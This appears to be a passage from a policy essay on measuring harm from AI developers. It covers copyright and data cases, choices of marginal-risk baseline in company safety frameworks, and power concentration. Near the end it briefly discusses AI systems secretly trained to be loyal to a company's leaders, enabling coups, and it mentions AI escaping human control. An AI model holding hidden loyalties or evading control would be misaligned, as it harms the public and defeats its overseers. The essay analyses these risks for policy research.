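Thomson Reuters had not sold any such licences to others. The court held that this didn't disprove a market, and relied partly on Thomson Reuters' own use of the headnotes to train its AI search products. According to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the judges did not address circularity, but they had already decided that ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best", meaning that it served nearly the same purpose as the original. Baker Botts suggests that this first factor may work as a threshold. A lost fee may be irrelevant if a court finds the training transformative, but may otherwise decide the fourth factor.

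If that is right, a judge decides whether the owner may charge before anyone counts the fee as a loss. A definition of harm could explicitly follow the same order by first stating which uses of data require payment. The fee would then be needed only to measure the harm, not to establish that there was any.

Dilution claims partly avoid this problem because they count lost book sales, which authors can measure without assuming a right to charge for training. Mass Law Blog argues that dilution revives the circularity. That seems wrong about measuring the loss, since the gardening author's 1,000 copies don't depend on a licence market. But it has a point about entitlement, because someone still has to decide that these lost sales count as harm when sales lost to a better human writer don't.

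The appeals court did not decide that question for models that write new text, because ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions. The Kadrey plaintiffs asked for permission to appeal early, which Meta (2026) opposed in June. In November, The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) listed the main cases against OpenAI and Microsoft as still pending.

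### Books that Anthropic took without paying

Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated copies differently from its training. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books to build a permanent library, and he found that these copies displaced sales "copy for copy". The copyright holders' entitlement to those sales was not in dispute, because anyone who wants to keep a new copy of a book normally has to buy one.

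The size of the loss is less clear. Anthropic argued that it could have borrowed the books from a library or bought them second-hand, and in either case the authors would have received nothing. It later bought printed books in bulk, mostly used, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* notes. If an author earns $2 from a new copy and nothing from a used one, the but-for test gives a loss of $2 or zero, depending on which copy Anthropic would have bought. Alsup refused to give Anthropic credit for lawful alternatives it had not used. He also rejected its argument that one lost sale was too small to matter, reasoning that excusing everyone who took a book this way would destroy the market.

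In the same order, Alsup accepted that a loss might not be harm. Anthropic had scanned printed books it owned, destroying the originals, and he assumed that this cost authors some sales of digital copies. He didn't count those lost sales against Anthropic, because the law doesn't give authors the exclusive right to change a book's format in this way.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, Anthropic settled the case in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion, and the settlement covered only its past liability for pirated works. The sum is a poor estimate of what authors lost, because copyright owners can claim statutory damages without proving a lost sale, so Anthropic's liability could far exceed the price of the books.

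### Paying to keep others out

A developer's rivals lose nothing when it copies a public website, but they may lose a lot if the website then closes to them. *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*, by the legal scholar Botero Arcila, describes how the discussion site Reddit changed its terms for software that collects its posts. Commercial developers now need a separate agreement, most likely for a fee. A start-up that used the posts for free is worse off, but so far the loss comes from Reddit's decision to charge, not from any developer's purchase.

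Fees can still favour a developer that has accumulated money and compute. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. Anthropic spent about a hundred times as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, so it could easily afford such licences, while a start-up with $50 million in total could not. Meta also found that individual authors usually hold the rights and that no organisation licenses them collectively, which makes negotiating expensive for everyone.

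An exclusive licence makes the developer's part in the loss much easier to see. Suppose a website could sell copies of its archive to four developers for $20 million each. Extra copies cost it almost nothing, so a developer that wants to be the only buyer must offer more than $80 million. That developer gets the same files it could have had for $20 million and pays more than $60 million extra only to exclude its rivals. If the archive would have been worth $30 million to each rival, each loses the $10 million it would have gained by buying a copy.

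The price of a chip doesn't show whether a developer bought it to keep it from rivals, since the developer might have outbid them because it needed the chip more. With data, a rule writer can compare a deal with the same deal minus its exclusivity clause, as with the cloud partnerships. Both parties will often have written down what that clause was worth to them. The comparison works less well if the website would only have sold its data exclusively, because the developer's other rivals would then have been shut out anyway.

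ROSS faced a more complete exclusion. Thomson Reuters kept its headnotes for its own products, so ROSS could not have bought access at any price. But the court opinions that the headnotes summarize were free for anyone to use, and the judges counted this against ROSS. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training Rejects Non-Generative AI's* quotes their remark that "ease is not a justification for copying". Similarly, a rival of Nozick's drug researcher may buy the same common chemicals but can't demand the finished drug.

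### User data and the Google search case

A developer gets some data only because it has customers. Conversations with a chatbot record which questions people ask, which answers they reject and how they rephrase a request that failed. A competitor can't collect these records from the public web. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that companies obtain valuable data through billions of small exchanges of this kind, in which each user gives up information for a service and has no power to negotiate.

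The largest product collects the most data on rare requests. If one request in 10 million concerns a certain obscure tax form, a service with a billion requests a day receives about 100 about that form, while one with 10 million receives about one. The larger service can use the extra data to improve its answers, which attracts more users and brings in more data. Extra records probably help less and less with common questions that both services receive thousands of times a day.

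In September 2025, a US court ordered Google to share data of this type. Judge Amit Mehta had found that Google unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. He ordered it to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how users interact with results. The baseline for such a remedy is a market without the unlawful payments, in which rivals would have had more users and so more data. Nobody can say how much more, and the order could only move rivals closer to that position.

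Under this baseline, an AI developer that gained its users by building a better chatbot causes no harm, even if its lead in user data is as large as Google's. A legislator who wanted such a developer to share its data would need a different baseline, such as equal access.

Sharing search data also raises a privacy problem that sharing chips doesn't, because the people who typed the searches may not want more companies to see them. A remedy meant to help competitors could leave users with less privacy than they had under the monopoly.

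### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Copying a text can also affect whether people write new ones. Botero Arcila and other supporters of open data had argued that wide reuse would create value without degrading the source. She now thinks that assumption may not hold for generative AI. For example, people post a chatbot's errors online, and search engines then show them as facts. Readers who get answers from a chatbot may also stop visiting the sites where people used to write such answers.

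Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, is the most closely studied case. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on the site with activity on similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these forums.

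The comparison removes declines that would have happened anyway. For example, if posts on Stack Overflow fell by 40% while posts on the other forums fell by 20%, the relative fall would be 1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 25%. Some members of the comparison forums probably used ChatGPT too, so the three researchers regard their estimate as a lower bound.

The same researchers found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users, and no significant change in the quality of posts. This suggests that the missing questions weren't mostly duplicates from beginners, which would matter less. Burtch, Lee and Chen, in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), found instead that the decline was concentrated among newer users. They also found no decline in programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there partly for company. The damage therefore seems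 to depend on the site, so the Stack Overflow figure shouldn't be generalized to all shared sources.

The evidence for Wikipedia is weaker. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, and attributed the decline to generative AI and social media. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the decline either one caused. Page views also don't measure contributions. Wikipedia could lose many readers and keep its editors, although new editors come from its readership.

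The Stack Overflow study comes unusually close to isolating one developer's effect, because ChatGPT had few widely used competitors in its first six months. A similar study would be much harder now. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, most programmers would switch to another company's model rather than return to Stack Overflow. Under the but-for test, OpenAI would therefore be responsible for very little of the loss. Comparison groups are also disappearing as chatbots improve at mathematics and spread to more countries.

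Even an accurate estimate would measure the effect of offering a chatbot, not of accumulating data. A model trained without Stack Overflow data could still draw programmers away from the site if it had learned to code from manuals and published software. Those programmers benefit because they get an answer in seconds. The harm falls mostly on people who would later have found that answer on a public page, including smaller AI developers that would have trained on it.

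### A world of more diverse information markets

Vincent and colleagues argue that these losses are connected. Because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price toward zero. Writers and researchers have earned a return only because barriers such as copyright and the difficulty of extracting insights from a large body of text slowed copying. AI removes much of that difficulty. The gains then go to whoever has the capital to act on the information. The people who produce it have less reason to continue, or they start keeping it secret.

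Vincent and colleagues propose that data producers bargain collectively. Journalists, scientists or members of an online community would pool their rights in a trusted organisation, which would negotiate payment and limits on use with AI companies. They reject simply making all information public, because they think the richest developers would benefit most. They suggest that pooled data might instead carry an open licence with an exception for market leaders, so that small developers could use it freely but the largest would have to negotiate.

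Data owners could get more by bargaining together. Suppose 1,000 journalists each own an archive. All the archives together are worth $50 million to a developer, but it could replace any one of them with other text for $100. If the journalists negotiate separately, each can get at most $100, for a total of $100,000. If they all refuse together, they can ask for up to $50 million. OpenAI relied on the weak position of single contributors when it responded to a lawsuit by *The New York Times* by saying that no one source contributes meaningfully to training its models.

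The same figures make it difficult to use this world as a baseline. Vincent and colleagues suggest that a few dominant developers could end up with less capable AI than "a counterfactual world with more diverse information markets", where people had better reasons to produce new information. But they don't specify how many bargaining organisations that world contains, what prices they reach or how much more people write. Compared with that world, each journalist has lost about $10,000 if the journalists' organisation won $10 million, or about $40,000 if it won $40 million. The amount depends on the organisation's bargaining strength, which facts about today's market don't determine.

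The direction of the effect is also uncertain. An organisation that held out for a high price might leave developers with less data and worse models for years before any extra writing made up for the loss. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that producers could form unhealthy cartels. Competition law may treat their joint ventures as price-fixing, so they ask regulators for a safe harbour, much as developers have asked for an exemption to slow down together.

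A narrower comparison would be possible if newspapers in one country began to bargain as a group while those in a similar country did not. Researchers could then compare payments, staffing and the number of articles in both countries before and after the change. That would give a usable baseline for newspapers' income, but it would not show what one developer had taken from them, because the group would be negotiating with all the developers at once.

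## Capabilities: the baselines in company safety frameworks

A capability can harm people who never wanted access to it. If a new model helps criminals break into a hospital's systems, patients are harmed even though nobody has taken compute or data from them. AI developers mostly judge such dangers by marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to a baseline, rather than absolute risk, which is the total danger regardless of whose models contribute to it. A developer that chooses the baseline for its own model therefore decides how much of the total risk it is responsible for.

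### Four baselines for one model

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, describe several baselines that a developer could use:

- human performance, or what people can do without any AI model;
- the world at an earlier date, such as 2023;
- the company's own previous model;
- a competitor's model.

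An earlier date is a prior-state baseline. So is the company's previous model, but that baseline moves forward with every release. A competitor's model is close to the replacement baseline, because people could use it instead if this developer held back.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

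A simple model of cyberattacks shows how far apart the two can be. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build such models from four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate the damage from attackers who use little or no AI, then how much AI adds. With invented numbers and damage of $1 million per successful attack, the results might be:

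| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | $20 million |
| Models already available | 100 | 20 | 4% | $80 million |
| A new model as well | 100 | 20 | 4.2% | $84 million |

The new model adds $4 million on the post-AI baseline. On the pre-AI baseline the increase is $64 million, most of which would have occurred without this model. A company that refused to add more than $10 million could release the model under the post-AI baseline but not under the pre-AI one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use, so a reader who learns only that a model adds "little" risk can't tell which baseline the company used.

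### Clauses about competitors

Thirteen developers had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Version | How other models enter the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It may lower its required safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
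| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
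| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what the model adds to public research and existing tools |

Some of the six cases are weak. Amazon's wording mentions internet search as an existing tool and may not refer to rivals' models. Meta's wording is a but-for test. Read literally, it means that if two companies release models that could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

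Only Anthropic and OpenAI explain why they have such a clause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. The competitor clause is an exception to this commitment. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created the danger, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it used the exception, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting government authorities.

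OpenAI's reason for allowing an adjustment is that a rival's release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

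Neither company mentions the cost of safeguards as a reason, though Williams and colleagues suspect it matters. They add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. European law may be more permissive with AI. The Code of Practice seems to let developers take openly available models into account when they set security measures, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

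### What a company would have to establish

To use such a clause properly, a company has to know that the rival's model has reached the dangerous capability. This is hard to establish even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model required them. A company judging a rival's model may have only press releases and published test scores, which can exaggerate performance or rely on different tests. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it will lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet.

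The developer then has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who chats with a model can't see what the company removed from its training data. Two developers may also use different techniques that work equally well. OpenAI itself seems to lack this knowledge about its rivals. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, OpenAI cited its recent pause in training as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's own clause requires it to rigorously confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker, which a company without that knowledge could not do.

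Finally, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. For misuse, this depends on what criminals would otherwise do. They may not know that the rival's model could help them, or may find it hard to run, especially if they have to install an open-weight model themselves. They may also get more out of two unprotected models than one, because each is good at different parts of the task.

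The total harm from accidents depends on how many people use each model. Suppose a small developer's chatbot gives dangerous health advice to 20 of every million users, and a large developer's chatbot does so to 2. If the small developer has 10 million users and the large one has 100 million, each harms 200 people. If the large developer relaxed its safeguards to the small one's level, it would harm 2,000 people, and the total would rise from 400 to 2,200. Staying slightly more protective than the rival, as OpenAI promises to do, would barely help, because at 19 per million the large developer would still harm 1,900. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this increase. A comparison between two models leaves out the developer's size, even though its size is why relaxing its safeguards would harm so many people here.

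### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), addresses competitors' actions in its main structure, where previously they were covered by an exception. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

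A second reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The new policy describes the old one as a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. This slightly overstates the old commitment, given the competitor clause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and he holds the company responsible for that impression. Critics think the change went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints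 by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

The policy does restrict how Anthropic may argue from marginal risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards;
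- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. These rules meet much of Alaga and Chen's demand for clarity about baselines, but they don't limit how high the total risk may go.

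Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Other developers' risks are unavoidable if Anthropic can do nothing about them, but not if the developers could agree to stop together. If every developer treats the others' models as unavoidable, each can make the same argument, and the argument itself helps the risks persist.

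An appendix ties some of Anthropic's duties to its position relative to competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate its own AI research, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them, and delay if necessary. Its duties therefore increase as its lead grows, but a competitor without strong protections can release it from the commitment to delay by catching up, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

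These clauses may soon apply. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, though it had not found that any current model exceeded it. It was also considering further changes to the policy. In late November, Anthropic delayed its development of new models by six weeks and said it would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed enough by January (Tahiti Infos, *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*). A developer can evidently delay development without first showing that its rivals will do the same.

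### OpenAI's framework after August 2026

OpenAI's position is less settled. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework to classify a new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

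The competitor clause would be little use to a company that reached such a level first, because it would have no equally capable rival to point to. But if that company released its model, later developers could argue for weaker safeguards, because a post-AI baseline would then include the first model and a second would add less to it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, suggests that the company may rely less on comparisons in future. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce such documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections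 at each stage, from isolated test environments during research to defences against misuse after release. The clause from April 2025 appears to be OpenAI's latest published wording on competitors. If a safety case had to show that a model was safe, it would be a stricter test than that clause, because a rival's recklessness is not evidence that OpenAI's own model is safe.

### How small increases add up

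Even if a company measures marginal risk perfectly, total risk can rise a lot. Suppose AI-assisted attacks cause $100 million of damage a year, and a rule forbids any release that would increase the existing damage by more than 10%. Developers could still release ten models that each increase it by 8%.

| Release | Damage afterwards | Increase over the previous situation | Increase since the start |
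|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $108 million | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | $117 million | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | $147 million | 8% | 47% |
| 6 | $159 million | 8% | 59% |
| 10 | $216 million | 8% | 116% |

All ten releases pass, yet the damage more than doubles, because 1.08 to the tenth power is about 2.16. A 10% limit measured from the starting point would stop the second release, and a fixed cap of $150 million would stop the sixth.

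A developer can also take advantage of the moving baseline. One model that added 16.6% would fail, but the developer could release it in two stages of 8% each and pass both times. Increases can also accumulate across ten companies that release only one model each. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which a single company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

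The example assumes that nothing reduces the damage between releases. If defenders used the new models to repair their software and cut the damage by 5% after each release, the damage would reach about $129 million after ten releases. But a rule based only on the latest step does not show whether defenders are offsetting the increases.

### When the third developer adds almost nothing

Marginal risk can also be small because the danger is already enormous. Suppose three developers are trying to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, and only a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then. Whoever succeeds first determines the outcome: a safe system prevents later unsafe ones, while an unsafe one kills everyone. With *n* developers,

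chance of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

This gives 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these probabilities, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures.

Each of the three developers can claim to be the one that adds 2.88 points, and those claims add up to less than a tenth of the total risk. The Shapley value would assign each developer 29.76 points. If each had only a 50% chance of succeeding, the total risk would fall to 78.75%, but the third developer's contribution would rise to 11.25 points. A rule that allowed each developer to add at most 5 points would therefore stop the third developer in the 50% case, even though it would let that developer continue in the original case, where the total risk is higher.

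When risks are small and independent, a second one adds nearly as much as the first. If two laboratories each have a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous virus in a given month, the chance of at least one leak is 1.99%, so neither can excuse its poor security by pointing to the other's. A rival's conduct reduces a developer's marginal risk only to the extent that both would cause the same loss.

The calculation with three developers also treats their plans as fixed. An extra competitor might make the others hurry and take less care, and would then add more than 2.88 points. If the three could agree to stop, the relevant comparison would be with no developer at all, and their joint decision to continue would account for all 89.28 points.

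Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could say that precautions at its own mine would not have prevented the cancer. Some legal systems hold every owner liable anyway.

### Fixed baselines, the transport rule and absolute limits

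There is still a good case for using marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so developers have little data for calculating an absolute probability, but they can test whether people complete a dangerous task more often with one model than with another. Considering marginal risk can also help developers avoid precautions that make no difference. If anyone can download a model that explains a certain attack, a developer that spends $50 million on blocking the same explanation may prevent very few attacks. The money might do more good if spent on repairing hospitals' software.

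A post-AI baseline is therefore reasonable for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much danger the public should have to accept, because the answer would depend on how much danger developers have already created.

A fixed historical baseline prevents this drift. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of scarce experts whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't change the comparison.

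But measuring against a fixed baseline counts the same danger once for every company whose model could cause it. In the earlier cyberattack example, damage rose from $20 million without AI to $84 million with it. If ten companies each offered a model that could cause the whole increase, each would appear to add $64 million, for a total of $640 million, ten times the actual increase. A regulator could use this measure to decide that the danger was too great, but not to divide the cost of the damage among the companies.

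Percentage limits also fail when the baseline is zero. Without AI, no AI system can escape human control, so any risk of losing control is infinitely larger than the pre-AI baseline in relative terms. In absolute terms, the marginal risk equals the total risk. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but a limit such as "no more than 10% above the baseline" would be meaningless for loss of control.

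European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If the state of the art in railways is 2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres and a careless operator has 10, a newcomer can have no more than 2. The competitor clauses instead move the baseline toward the developer with the weakest safeguards. GAMAB would also have stopped the first of the ten releases, because it allows no increase in risk. But it fits AI less well in other respects. A new train usually does the same job as an old one, whereas a model may be dangerous precisely because it can do something no earlier model could. The rule also doesn't limit the number of systems, so a second railway as safe as the first would pass, although it would bring more accidents.

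An absolute limit requires no comparison with other systems. American aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can work toward such a limit because they know a lot from records of how aircraft parts fail, but nobody has comparable records for advanced AI.

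OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting capabilities instead. InfoCom describes a plan for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could change as safety techniques improve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models passed a set level. The plan leaves open who would enforce these rules. It still relies partly on a human baseline, since the limits are relative to what people can do.

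The proposed measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Lower perplexity means better prediction:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next)

"Typical" here means the geometric average. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. The one that divides it into 100 pieces has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16, while the one that divides it into 200 has a perplexity of 2², or 4, although it predicts the passage no better. The measure also doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step, so a developer could increase its capabilities considerably without getting closer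 to the limit.

These rules work best for harms that a model causes through identifiable events, such as an attack or an accident. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method covers diffuse effects that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. The influence a developer gains from a long lead in capabilities would be at least as hard as those effects to estimate by multiplying a number of attempts by a chance of success.

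## Capability leads: whether power harms before it is used

A developer can gain influence from a long lead even if its models never cause an attack or an accident. Suppose D's best model is two years ahead of anything else on sale. D charges a fair price, and every customer is better off for using it. On the prior-state and absence baselines, D has harmed none of them. Some writers still think the customers have lost something, because they now depend on a company they can't resist, bargain with or leave.

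### Better off, but less able to leave

A relative loss is a loss of standing compared with someone else. It can happen while a person's own position stays the same or improves. In this invented example, B is a clinic that uses D's model:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of D's model to B | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Price B pays | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| B's gain | $80,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
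| B's gain from its best alternative | $70,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Extra amount D could charge before B would leave | $10,000 | $110,000 | $150,000 |

In year 2 D's model improves and the alternative doesn't. B's gain rises from $80,000 to $180,000, but D could now take back up to $110,000 of it by raising the price, leaving B with $70,000. Almost all of that loss would be a benefit B got from D's improvement, so it is hard to call D's lead a harm on these figures alone.

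Year 3 is more serious. B has let go of the staff who knew how to run the clinic without AI, so it has lost that way out and its best alternative is worth only $30,000. B's accounts look the same as in year 2, and D has not yet treated it badly, but D could now leave it $50,000 worse off than in year 1.

People can lose political influence in a similar way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought imagines an America where voters keep electing whoever offers them the most material benefits, and are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, steer investment and shape what people believe. These voters have gained income but lost nearly all their say in how the country is run.

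That loss fits the schema for harm if the interest at stake is influence rather than welfare. But influence is largely a matter of shares, so if every loss of influence counted, there would be harm almost everywhere. If a hundred newcomers join a hundred voters, each original voter's share of the vote falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the newcomers have harmed nobody. A relative loss needs some further feature to count as harm. Political philosophers and writers on AI disagree about whether that feature is the use of power or the lack of any check on it.

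### Accounts that wait for power to be used

Stead and Hobbs define power, following the sociologist Max Weber, as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They speak of extreme AI-driven power concentration when AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully challenge or undo. The definition has three parts:

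- **Acquiring power.** An actor gains an advantage from better models, from more hardware, or from combining AI with something it already has, such as a government's security services. A lead in models may grow slowly, open up quickly if AI systems start to improve themselves, or change hands at once if someone steals or seizes them.
- **Disempowering a majority.** The actor uses this power against others. It might stage a coup, dictate terms to industries that can't do without its models, threaten military force, or control what people know.
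- **Entrenchment.** The arrangement becomes very hard to reverse, for example because a leader no longer needs the cooperation of officials and soldiers, or because the alternatives to the leader's AI systems have disappeared.

D, with its two-year lead and fair prices, has completed only the first part. Stead and Hobbs would say it has created a risk but not yet a harm.

Their own examples don't all fit this requirement. One, listed under economic disempowerment, is the large-scale loss of income from work. That could happen because thousands of employers each decide that D's model is cheaper than a clerk, without anyone at D using power over the clerks. Either such cases don't belong in the second part, or "using" power has to include selling a product that makes other people's labour worth less. That wider reading would again include all losses from ordinary competition.

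Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, describes a similar danger that doesn't require anyone to behave badly. She worries about a few people making all the important decisions about the future. The world is far from that now. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6% of world output. She sees three routes to such concentration, which could reinforce each other. A group might seize an institution, grow so rich that it can bypass governments, or erode other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

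The first route includes military coups, which Hadshar has also studied with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. Past coups required people willing to carry them out, though sometimes very few. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin). AI could remove that requirement if military systems obeyed one official, if someone had secretly trained them to be loyal to a company's leaders, or if an attacker hacked many of them at once. A developer far ahead of everyone else could more easily hide such a loyalty, because outsiders might lack AI systems good enough to detect it. Hadshar presents these scenarios as speculative, and existing examples of hidden objectives in AI systems are basic and easy to find.

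Hadshar also considers what would be wrong with rule by a benevolent group. People might be richer than today's billionaires and face less repression, since rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to silence anyone. But the people they ruled would have no say, fewer ways of life would survive, and the rulers' moral mistakes could become permanent. She notes that lacking a say is bad in itself only on some philosophical views. Someone who values political power purely as protection against tyranny would have no such objection to a ruler guaranteed to stay kind.

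Hadshar's notes *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* observe that some people use the term for most of the dangers of AI, including a takeover by AI systems themselves. She prefers narrower categories, partly because humans could lose power without anyone concentrating it. If a great many AI systems held power and no humans did, she would call that a power shift. She also distinguishes deliberate attempts to gain power from cases where nobody plans the result, and sees a spectrum between them. A definition of harm that requires an actor to use its power would miss the unplanned cases.

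A lead in building models also doesn't determine who directs them. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* describes control as still fairly diffuse, because so many users decide what the systems do. But if D stops selling its model and keeps it for its own staff, the same lead gives D control. Restricting access therefore deserves attention separately from the lead itself.

### The case against kind masters

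Republican political theory, an old tradition of thought about free citizens, holds that power can wrong people before anyone uses it. Its central idea is domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

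The argument starts from a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be free, and hardly anyone accepts that. Republican theorists say he is unfree because the master could still interfere. The slave has to keep the master's wishes in mind, and will probably adjust to them without being ordered to. A promise of gentle treatment would not be enough, because he would still be relying on the master to keep it. He is free only if something other than the master's goodwill protects him.

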